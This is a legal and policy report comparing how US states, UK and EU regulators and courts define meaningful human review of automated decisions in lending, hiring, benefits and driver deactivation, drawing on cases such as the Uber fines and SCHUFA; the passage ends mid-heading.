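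The draft gave a company ten days from receiving a request for review to confirm receipt and explain how it would handle the request, and 45 days from receipt to finish the review and respond. Suppose a landlord decides on March 1 not to renew a tenant's lease, which ends on April 30. The Act gives him thirty days to tell her why, and he does so on March 31. If she requests a review on April 5, he must confirm receipt by April 15 and respond by May 20, which is 80 days after the decision and 20 days after she had to leave. To address this problem, the draft required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but a landlord who had already promised the apartment to someone else could say that suspension was not possible.

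The 45 days limited how long the company could take. The draft set no minimum time for the reviewer to spend on the file.

The draft did say much more than the Act about who the reviewer should be. Whenever feasible, she could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. She needed knowledge of the subject in proportion to the seriousness of the decision, and training in objectivity, in the information the system had considered, and in the subject itself. Her authority also had to be "meaningful", not just formal, which required that upper management not steer her decision and that the company protect her from retaliation. A clerk who is afraid to contradict her manager would not have met this definition, though she meets Washington's.

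These standards applied only to reviews that consumers requested. In one of the draft's sample notices, a student learns that "a human reviewer verified the outcome" of a scholarship decision. The draft did not require that earlier reviewer to be independent or to look at any evidence.

### Choosing the kind of review

The Colorado Department of Law defined a meaningful review as one that could change the adverse outcome, and let the reviewer decide what form it would take. If the consumer's circumstances suggested that the software had malfunctioned, the review could consist of fixing it and running the decision again. If the software had lacked important information or considered the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably need to look at the consumer's evidence herself.

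The draft gave three examples. In the first, a property management company declines to renew a low-income resident's lease because its software predicts that she won't pay rent. The data include several violations of her rental agreement but omit that investigators had cleared her of some. Running the software again would not help because the data would still lack this information, so the reviewer must read the resident's evidence. In the second example, the same resident has no violations and has always paid on time. Her data are correct but the prediction makes no sense, so the reviewer audits the software. If the company can't repair it, the reviewer must examine the evidence from scratch.

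In the third example, a store's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the store's threshold and confirms the refusal. According to the draft, the reviewer does not have to review the underlying evidence, because the system "functioned as expected".

This example is hard to reconcile with the Act, under which a reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence and does not default to the output. The store's reviewer has confirmed that the software applied the threshold correctly, but she has not considered whether the credit score was right or whether the customer was a good risk despite it. She has therefore checked the software without reviewing the decision. That is true even if there is a good reason to deny the customer a second look, which there might be if a fixed threshold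 leaves nothing to judge and a human who made exceptions would treat customers less equally.

The rule that automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in the review contains a similar tension. If the technology malfunctioned, the review could consist of correcting it and running it again.

In the draft's lease examples, the reviewer also decides whether the appropriate review would be commercially reasonable, weighing seven factors that include the harm to the consumer, the size of the company and the cost. This is awkward because she must judge whether the company can afford her work, even though management may not steer her. The company had to prove that it could not. Where the harm was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", which in the draft's examples includes the loss of housing, the draft presumed that review was reasonable. The company could rebut the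 presumption by showing that review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome, though showing the last of these would require someone to form a view of the case before reviewing it.

The reviewer's response had to state what kind of review she conducted, which factors she considered and why she confirmed or overrode the decision. Her reasons had to refer to the evidence in the case, so a general description of how the software works was not enough. The company also had to record her identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, the result and a written justification.

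An inspector could have used these records to see that an official spent 60 seconds on each of 420 matches. The records would have been less useful for judging whether she considered the evidence, because the company had to record what was available to her, not what she opened. An inspector might be able to tell from her written justifications, unless she pasted the same one into every file.

The Colorado Department of Law also proposed that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". A reversal shows that the reviewer had real authority and used it. But the same would be true of a reviewer who reversed decisions at random, and this indicator would miss a reviewer who correctly confirmed a refusal after an hour's work.

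### The definitions compared

| Element | Washington (2020) | New York (2024, repealed) | California regulations (2025) | Colorado Act (2026) | Colorado proposed rules (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Alter the decision | Intervene or alter the decision | Make or change the decision based on own analysis | Approve, modify or override | No steering by upper management; protection from retaliation |
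| Training | Set topics, including the system's limitations | In using the system | None named, but must know how to use the output | In conducting the review | Objectivity, the system's information, the subject matter |
| Information about the system | Only what the training covers | Must understand risks, limitations and functionality | Must know how to interpret the output | Access to intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors | Company records that the reviewer had this access |
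| Evidence weighed | Not specified | Not specified | Output and other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence | Depends on the type of review |
| Independence from the output | Not specified | Not specified | Own analysis | Must not default to the output | New reviewer where feasible; no automated assistance |
| Timing of review | Not specified | "Continued" | Before the decision | After a request; no deadline | Confirm in 10 days, finish in 45 |
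| Records | Enough to audit against the agency's own policy | None in the definition | None in the test | Enough to show compliance, kept for three years | Reviewer, times, evidence, result and reasons |
| Important undefined words | "Review", "oversight" | "Understand", "control" | "Analyze", "relevant" | "Primary evidence", "default", "sufficient" | "Steering", "feasible", "basic human need" |

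Colorado's Department of Law tried to clarify several of the Act's terms, but often used other terms that need interpreting. It explained authority as freedom from "steering", and the ability to consider evidence as an understanding "commensurate" with the consequences. The examples probably give companies more guidance than these phrases, since a landlord can compare his own case with that of the resident whose record omitted the investigations. None of the five texts requires the reviewer to reach a view before seeing the system's output or sets a minimum time for a review.

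### Adoption and the court order

The Department revised the August proposal on October 6, after receiving more than sixty comments, and adopted rules on November 19. Mondaq reports that the October revision refined the duties of human review. The National Law Review reports that the adopted rules list factors for commercial reasonableness, but its article does not mention the 45-day limit or the requirements for an independent reviewer, so the adopted rules may not include them.

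The rules were also not yet final as of November 27, according to Moore & Van Allen. The Attorney General still had to issue a formal opinion on them, and they would become final twenty days after publication.

Part of the rulemaking concerned when the Act applies. The August proposal offered two tests for when a system "materially influences" a decision and asked the public to choose between them, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). Both presumed material influence if the system scored or classified the person, the decision-maker reviewed the result, and the decision was consistent with it. A landlord who agreed with the software in rejecting a tenant would have to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that he had made his own judgment. The presumption would not apply if he rejected the tenant against the software's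 advice.

Enforcement depends on xAI's federal lawsuit, *xAI v. Weiser*, which began as a challenge to Colorado's original AI law. The US Department of Justice intervened in April 2026. On April 27, the court entered an order, agreed to by the parties, restricting the Attorney General's enforcement of both the original law and its replacement. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until December 17, to request a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The restriction lasts until fourteen days after the court rules on that request. Moore & Van Allen caution that xAI may not make the request.

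The order does not invalidate the Act, so companies must still comply from January 1, 2027. But the order may prevent enforcement against early violations altogether, rather than just delay it. Legal 500 says it bars the Attorney General from investigating or pursuing violations that occur on or before the fourteenth day after the ruling. Suppose a landlord ignores a tenant's request for review in January and the court rules on March 1. On that reading, the Attorney General could pursue violations that occur after March 15, but not the one in January. Moore & Van Allen say only that he cannot enforce the Act until the fourteen days have passed, which would let him pursue the January violation later. The difference matters to the tenant because she cannot sue under the Act herself.

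## How do UK and EU authorities decide whether a human was really involved?

European and British authorities ask whether someone with the power to change a decision considered the case before the decision took effect. If nobody did, they treat the decision as solely automated, even if an employee clicked the final button. They also expect organizations to show what their staff did, and Uber lost a case in Amsterdam in 2023 because it could not.

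### Article 22 and the guidelines of 2018

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that under two of these exceptions, the organization must let the person contest the decision with a human.

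The difficulty is the word "solely" in Article 22, which, read literally, covers only decisions made with no human involvement. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* includes this reading: for a decision to be solely automated, "there must be no human involvement in the decision-making process". Under this reading, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to press a key.

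Europe's data protection authorities had rejected that reading in February 2018, in guidelines they issued together as the Article 29 Working Party. They wrote that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person responsible needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

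The requirements of authority and competence roughly match Washington's requirements of authority and training. Washington has no equivalent of the duty to consider the data, because that duty concerns what the reviewer does with the case. The authorities also told organizations to use the impact assessment they carry out before risky processing to record how far, and at what stage, a human takes part in the decision.

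The guidelines do not bind courts, and they leave many cases unresolved between an employee who never influences a decision and one who weighs every file. If a loan officer follows the software 99 times in 100, she has clearly influenced one decision. She may also have taken a real part in the other 99, depending on what she did with those files, but the guidelines contain no method for finding out.

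### The British wording

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adopted the regulators' word "meaningful" and made "no meaningful human involvement" the statutory test, so a British company can no longer argue that the law itself requires only that a human was present. Erskine-Fox notes that the new wording is not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs decisions made before February 5, 2026.

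Parliament used the same test for the police, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). A decision counts as significant under that part only if it affects the person adversely, whereas the general rules cover any legal effect, including a favorable one.

A minister could adjust this test by regulation, for example by declaring that a recruiter who opens every application has taken a meaningful part. An employer could then rely on that even if the ICO disagreed. The minister could also declare that approving a score without opening the application never counts. Without such regulations, organizations depend mostly on the ICO's guidance.

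### The ICO's draft conditions

The ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on March 31, 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) gives a non-exhaustive list of five conditions for meaningful involvement. The official who approved 420 face matches in one shift met every part of Washington's definition but would find these conditions harder to meet.

| Condition in the ICO's draft | What the official did | Met? |
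|---|---|---|
| Assesses and reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Looked at each match for 60 seconds before the refusal went out | Only if that was an assessment |
| Can influence the outcome | Her click settled each case | Yes |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Office policy let her overturn any match | Yes |
| Has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Took the course, but did not realize that most matches were wrong | Doubtful |
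| Takes into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | Saw two photographs and a score | Arguable |

The ICO's report on recruitment software, *Meaningful human involvement*, distinguishes a person who has real influence over a decision from one who applies a system's result "without meaningful consideration of whether the automated decision was appropriate". Someone who approves a match a minute for seven hours looks more like the second, so their review would probably not count as meaningful.

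The condition about data refers to the data on which the decision was based. The face-matching software used only photographs, so an agency that read the condition literally could withhold address history from the official and still claim to comply, even though that history would have exposed many of the false matches. The 2018 guidelines leave less room for this argument because they refer to all the relevant data.

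The ICO introduces the five conditions with "should", a word it generally uses for what it expects rather than what the law strictly requires. It uses "must" when it says that the human has to act before the organization applies the decision to the person, while the result can still change.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply the conditions every time they make a decision about someone. If a supervisor reviews only one file in ten, the decisions in the other nine are still solely automated. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work before anyone applies. Entering the data that the system uses to decide does not count either. The organization should keep a record of how the human took part, but the draft, unlike Colorado's August proposal, does not specify what the record should contain.

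Applying a simple rule that a person set in advance does not count as automated decision-making. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its terminal rejects the others, the ICO considers that the shop's managers made the decision. But a lettings platform makes an automated decision when it evaluates someone's rental history and behavior to decide whether she may rent an expensive property. The same presumably applies to a lender that refuses everyone who scores below 600, because software evaluates the applicants even though managers chose the threshold.

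The ICO's draft gives an example of meaningful involvement that is less demanding than its conditions. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The ICO does not say whether the manager asked the employee why he was late or checked that the clock worked. If rereading the attendance record is enough, the manager may have taken account of the relevant data without learning anything the system had not already recorded.

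The draft also explains why the Act singles out profiling, the automated use of personal data to analyze or predict someone's behavior. In the ICO's view, profiles are often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge. Unlike an attendance record, which lists specific days, a score for "resourcefulness" gives a manager little to check. The draft does not specify how much profiling is too much.

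Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* finds that the draft puts more emphasis than before on the reviewer's capacity to understand the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarized the ICO's earlier view that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding the system, a concern the draft no longer lists. It also reported the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. An organization that keeps no evidence of its reviews may therefore struggle to show that its decisions were not solely automated, even if its reviewers were careful.

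### Involvement before, intervention after

UK law distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while the organization is making the decision and determines whether the rules apply. Human intervention is a safeguard that a person can request after a solely automated decision, as the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains.

Suppose a bank's software refuses to raise a customer's credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer complains. That review is human intervention, but even if the employee spends an hour on the case and reverses the refusal, the original decision was still solely automated. The bank owed the customer an explanation of the refusal from the start.

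The ICO expects anyone who reviews a decision afterwards to consider any additional evidence the customer provides, as well as the data the system used. The draft places no such duty on an employee who takes part before the decision is made, so it does not restore the chance to be heard that an applicant loses when that employee's involvement takes her case outside the rules.

The organization must respond to a request within a month, or within three months if the case is complex. The ICO also wants it to monitor the results, since frequent reversals may mean the system is performing badly.

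The guidance is still a draft, as far as the regulator's publications show. The ICO closed its consultation on May 29 (ICO, 2026). According to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), it would withdraw the previous version only after finalizing the new one. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated November 13, still lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. A statutory code of practice, which the guidance will inform, was also still pending on November 9, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

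### Red, amber and green candidates

The ICO's recruitment study shows how the test applies to ordinary office practice. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator engaged with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed their software only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that they were in practice using it to make solely automated ones.

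The employers' argument had some basis, because a person clicked on the name of every candidate who advanced. Their software gave each candidate a "fit" score based on written applications or skills tests, using weights the recruiter had chosen. Hiring managers had instructions to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to manually select candidates for the next stage.

But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when hundreds of people applied. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates. It describes a manager whose dashboard shows each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. She was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers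 these rejections solely automated.

One hiring process can therefore include real human review for some candidates and none for others. Suppose 300 people apply, and the software rates 40 green, 80 amber and 180 red. The manager reads all the green applications and half of the ambers. She has taken a meaningful part in 80 decisions, and the other 220 are solely automated, although all 300 went through the same dashboard and manager. An auditor who asked only whether the company had a human reviewer would miss this difference.

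The neglected candidates are also the ones the software's mistakes hurt. The manager will probably discover a wrong green rating when she reads the application, but nobody will discover a wrong red one. Her reviews can therefore improve the shortlist without correcting any unjust rejections.

The ICO lets employers either involve a human in each decision about each candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. At five minutes each, reading the other 220 applications would take the manager about 18 hours. If the company instead provided the safeguards and one in ten rejected candidates asked for human intervention, she would have to read only 22 applications, in less than two hours. Automating the decisions may therefore take less staff time than reviewing every application. However, the company would have to tell each of the 220 candidates which factors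 had counted against them, and some fit scores are hard to explain in those terms.

A brief human check is sometimes enough. If a job requires a truck license and a candidate has none, reading her essay on teamwork would not change the decision, and the ICO acknowledges that employers may use software to filter by specific criteria set in advance. The candidates rated red were different because their rating combined many traits that a manager might reasonably have judged differently.

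The study is weaker evidence of how common the problem is. The ICO does not report how many of the employers fell short or how many rejections it examined, and "unlikely to review" is an inference about managers' habits rather than a count of unopened applications. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. But that figure covers only employers who acknowledge automation, while most of those in the ICO's study believed they had not automated anything.

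### Uber's fraud team in court

An employer that claims human involvement may have to prove it. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by ride-hailing drivers against Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal whom it suspected of fraud, and the drivers demanded to know how it had reached those decisions. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of a solely automated decision, so the outcome depended on whether a human had really taken part.

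Uber argued that its software only raised suspicions, which a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before it deactivated anyone. This procedure seems stronger than most statutes require, because both people apparently had authority and acted before the permanent deactivation. The Amsterdam District Court accepted it as sufficient in 2021.

The Court of Appeal asked what the team had done in these cases. Uber had not adequately explained its employees' qualifications and knowledge, and it could not show that anyone had discussed the allegations with the drivers first. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. It treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

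The two courts considered the same procedure but reached opposite results because they asked for different evidence. The first accepted a description of how the team was supposed to work, while the second wanted proof that the team had worked that way for the drivers who were suing. The second court's standard is demanding, since a company may struggle to prove years later that it reviewed a case carefully, but the drivers had no access to the team's files and could not have proved that it hadn't.

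In the other rulings, the court also required the companies to disclose more about how their software set fares, allocated rides and scored drivers for fraud. Uber was slow to comply, and by October 2023 a court had ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

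### A score that the bank follows

The EU's Court of Justice had to decide what happens when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, whereas in Amsterdam the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company. The court ruled on December 7, 2023, in SCHUFA (C-634/21), a case named after a German credit agency. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor assessment of her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It maintained that it had made no decision about her, because lenders decide for themselves whether to lend.

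The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that had referred the case reported that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had weighed her data. SCHUFA knew, but would owe her nothing under Article 22. The court treated the score as the decision, which placed the duties on the company able to fulfill them. It left the German court to decide whether national law gave SCHUFA a valid exception. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's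 *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

This test does not depend on how carefully the lender's staff worked. An officer might study every file for an hour, conclude each time that SCHUFA was right, and refuse nearly all the low-scoring applicants. Her involvement would be meaningful under the 2018 guidelines, but the lender would still have drawn strongly on the score. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it did not rule that the lender's refusal was solely automated.

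Reliance on a score is easier to prove than inattention, because a regulator can compare scores with outcomes across thousands of applications without knowing what any officer was thinking. The judgment may also apply to companies that sell employers scores for how well applicants fit a job, if those employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. British courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the EU court decided it after the UK had left the EU.

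### The €825 million fine

On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and that the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

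The authority applied the simplest form of the test, which is whether any human had reviewed the decisions. In remarks quoted by PPC Land, its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, cooperated in the investigation, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the ground as "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The authorities did not need to judge whether a reviewer had enough time, training or independence, because they found there was no reviewer.

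Verdier's statement and the French and European summaries give this finding without the evidence for it. They do not mention logs, internal instructions or interviews with staff. They do describe how a flag or a low rating led automatically to deactivation. If Uber's records confirm that sequence, it would be good evidence for the finding on temporary blocks, because nobody can have reviewed a driver's case before the block if it happened the moment the software flagged him.

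Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*, and says its policies include human reviews and a chance to contest decisions. Evidence of this kind failed in the Amsterdam court case. To answer the authority, Uber would need to show that someone had considered individual drivers before they lost their accounts. The Amsterdam ruling does not settle the matter, however, because it concerned permanent deactivations for fraud, while the authority's finding concerns those for low ratings.

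Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the penalty, but it excludes the temporary fraud blocks and other years, and it has no bearing on whether a human considered those 126 cases.

The authority fined Uber partly for failing to tell drivers about the automated decisions. PPC Land notes that the summary of the decision does not divide the penalty between the two violations, so it does not show how much of the fine was for the missing review. The total is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum was 4 percent. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board reported in October that no court had yet given a final judgment.

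A company has a good reason to block a suspected fraudster before anyone has investigated, since every extra hour may cost its customers money. British law now makes this easier. Mills & Reeve explains that a company can rely on its legitimate interests to automate such a block if it provides the required safeguards, but cautions that this does not mean Uber's process would have been lawful in Britain.

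European law may move in a similar direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organizations may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, a company could meet those conditions even if a human could have made the decision instead, which would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. The proposal would make more automated decisions lawful, but it would not obviously change how an authority determines whether a decision was automated. The Dutch authority has been working on that question separately. In a draft released for consultation in March 2025, it argued that human assessors must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when the case calls for it.

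### The AI Act: being able to intervene

The EU's AI Act approaches the human's role from the other end, through the design of the system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

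- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, the organization using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

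The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

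Article 14 mostly concerns what a human reviewer is able to do, so an inspector can check before a system is first used whether it has an override button and whether the screen explains the score. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns what happened to a particular person, which an inspector can learn only afterward. The recruitment software with the red, amber and green ratings could fully satisfy Article 14, because the manager can open any application, overrule any rating and stop using the software at any time. But she rejected 180 people without considering them, so those decisions are solely automated under Article 22.

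Conversely, a provider could break the AI Act even though the candidates had a meaningful review. This would happen if a manager read all 300 applications carefully, but the software had no explanation screen and no way to stop it.

The duty to help people "remain aware" of automation bias falls between the two. A provider can display a warning beside each score, but a manager who knows that people defer to scores can still defer to this one. Human oversight under the Act also covers much more than individual decisions. An engineer who shuts down the software after noticing that it rejects nearly every applicant over fifty has overseen it well, even without reviewing any applications.

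Article 14 requires an actual review only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The user may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify these reviewers. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

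This rule may not apply to a benefits office that searches a gallery of 200,000 faces. The Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and an applicant who hands over her own photograph may count as actively involved. If the rule did apply, a second official would have to check each of the office's 2,100 matches, though the Act sets no minimum time for either official's check.

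## Why is "meaningful" hard to define precisely?

"Meaningful" is hard to define partly because human review serves several purposes, each of which requires something different of the reviewer. Legislators could largely solve that problem by choosing a purpose. A harder problem is that people mostly want to know whether the reviewer would have caught a mistake, and they can't tell this from a case in which she approved a correct output. Attention also comes in degrees, and a reviewer may have authority that she can't use in practice. Definitions often replace "meaningful" with a word that is just as open to interpretation.

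### Attention, understanding and independence

Human review varies by degree. An official may look at a face match for two seconds or two hours, know a lot or very little about how often the software errs, and rely on its answer slightly or completely. The extremes are easy to classify. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, an article about autonomous weapons, Crootof (2016) contrasts a well-trained, informed person who approves every action of a weapon with an untrained one who pushes a button whenever a red light goes on. The second person is a rubber stamp and probably a scapegoat too. Crootof sees a wide gray area between the two.

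A review can be strong in one respect and weak in another. One official checking automated photo matches spends ten minutes on each but believes the system almost never errs. Her colleague knows that about 95 percent of the matches are wrong but has only twenty seconds for each. A third official forms her own view of the photographs before she sees the system's score, but she doesn't have the applicants' address history. A legislature could require a minimum level each of attention, understanding and independence, or it could let more of one make up for less of another, and the word "meaningful" is compatible with either approach.

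Legislatures can draw a line that works well enough where there is no natural cut-off, as they do with voting ages, but a minimum review time is easier to fake than an age. The right amount of attention also depends on the case. A recruiter needs five seconds to see that an applicant for a driving job has no truck license, while an official might need an hour to discover that a benefits applicant has a twin.

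Defining meaningful review by its results has the same problem, because no particular error rate marks the point at which a review becomes meaningful. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts how Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44 percent were wrong. If the two groups of cases were otherwise similar, the reviewers spared many innocent people, but they still let through many false accusations. Somebody would have to decide whether that was good enough to count as meaningful review.

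### What the reviewer would have done

Two officials may approve the same correct match, one after checking the address history and the other without looking. They differ in what each would have done if the match had been false, which nobody can observe in this case.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that shows a yellow flag when it is unsure of a prediction. The paper points out that a reviewer who keeps agreeing with the software despite the flags may be rubber-stamping, or may have checked each prediction and found it sound.

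An agency can learn more by measuring how reviewers perform over many cases, but most of these laws concern a particular decision. Knowing that an official catches 70 percent of the wrong matches she sees is useful for assessing the official, but a claimant she refused cannot tell from that figure whether the official considered that claim properly.

Whether a reviewer would have noticed a mistake also depends on the mistake. If the software matched the applicant with a bearded man, even a careless official would probably notice, but if it matched her with her identical twin, even the most careful official could not tell from the photographs. Most reviewers would catch some errors and miss others, so a definition based on what they would have done has to specify which errors they should be able to catch.

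For predictions, there may be no right answer to check. Whether two photographs show the same woman is a fact, even if it is hard to establish. But Sargeant and colleagues note that software for lending or sentencing predicts an event that has not happened and may never happen, whatever anyone decides. If a loan officer follows a low score and refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so nobody can tell whether the officer failed to correct a mistake.

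### Authority that is costly to use

Statutory definitions usually give the reviewer authority to change the result, but her working conditions determine how much of that authority she can use. Suppose an official has two hours to clear sixty matches, about 57 of which are false. She can check and approve a match in one minute, but overturning one takes ten because she has to write a memo. Even if she recognizes every false match immediately, she can overturn only six and still clear all sixty in time.

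She also has to think about blame. If she approves a false match, the software made the mistake first, and her manager may never hear about it. If she overturns a correct one, the office pays a fraudulent claim because of a decision recorded under her name.

Crootof and colleagues describe a similar "double bind" among American doctors. To limit opioid prescriptions, many states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing certain drugs. Appriss, the company that built it, insists that its score is not meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes against the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the tool flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor collecting drugs, a mistake a doctor could easily correct if doing so didn't risk prosecution.

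Some legislators have tried to address these pressures. Khan describes a California bill, SB 1011, that would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also prohibited companies from designing systems or setting performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. That version would have been easier to apply, because an inspector can read a company's performance metrics but has to work out what impedes a worker. Another California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This could reassure a nurse who is afraid to override the system, but it might also make her less worried about following it.

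No employee is free of all pressure, so practical freedom is a matter of degree too. Some of the pressure is hard to find in documents, since a manager may never mention override rates but sigh whenever an official asks for more time.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements of this kind often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and asks lawmakers to assign responsibility in ways that avoid "scapegoating" the human. If "meaningful" describes only the reviewer's conduct, an agency that gives her two hours to review sixty matches can blame her for the poor reviews. The agency has to answer for that time limit if the definition also covers her working conditions.

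### Nine roles for a reviewer

Crootof and colleagues found that policymakers who require human involvement rarely explain what they want the human to do. The researchers list nine roles that a human might play in an automated decision, and one person can play several at once. The table applies these roles to the benefits office.

| Role | What the official does | Must she be able to change the result? |
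|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches false matches, unusual circumstances and bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it malfunctions | Yes, or at least be able to halt it |
| Justificatory | Explains the refusal | No, but she must understand the reasons for it |
| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answers for the refusal | Yes, if blaming her is to be fair |
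| Stand-in | Shows that the agency has done something about the risks | No |
| Friction | Slows down the refusals | No |
| "Warm body" | Keeps her job | No |
| Interface | Uploads the photograph and passes on the result | No |

Whether a review is meaningful depends on its purpose, such as showing applicants respect or correcting errors. An official who listens to an applicant for half an hour and clearly explains an automated match, but has no power to change it, shows her some respect but can't correct an error.

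The case for a hearing before an official who cannot change the decision depends on what dignity requires. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two arguments. In the strong one, human involvement in itself makes a decision less objectifying. In the weaker one, the human has to do something useful, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting her contest the decision. The weaker argument is more convincing, because an applicant who learns afterward that the official could not have changed anything may feel more insulted than if she had received a letter from a machine. A hearing that could have changed the result but did not is different, because the official took seriously the possibility that the applicant was right.

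The same person can also have different roles under a single clause. Crootof and colleagues consider a regulator who wants a human involved when police use facial recognition. The human might correct errors, protect women and people of color from the software's higher error rates, take over when the software malfunctions, put a human touch on the decision, take responsibility for it, or slow down surveillance. A department that wanted only to slow down surveillance could limit each detective to ten searches a day, but that would do little to make any one search more accurate.

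Human reviewers have some roles that nobody wants to admit to. An organization may keep a reviewer so that it has someone to blame, and a profession may defend its members' jobs by arguing that they catch errors. A human may also make a decision look more legitimate without improving it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman, who found that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. An organization that cares mainly about appearances therefore has a reason to add a reviewer even if she achieves nothing.

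Crootof and colleagues recommend that legislators state what role they intend the human to play, or at least require those who build or use a system to do so. They cite the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of a vague goal, because it required human oversight to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They thought it might be "nearly impossible" to verify that a human was achieving this, partly because people disagree about what counts as fairness or discrimination.

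### Replacing one open word with another

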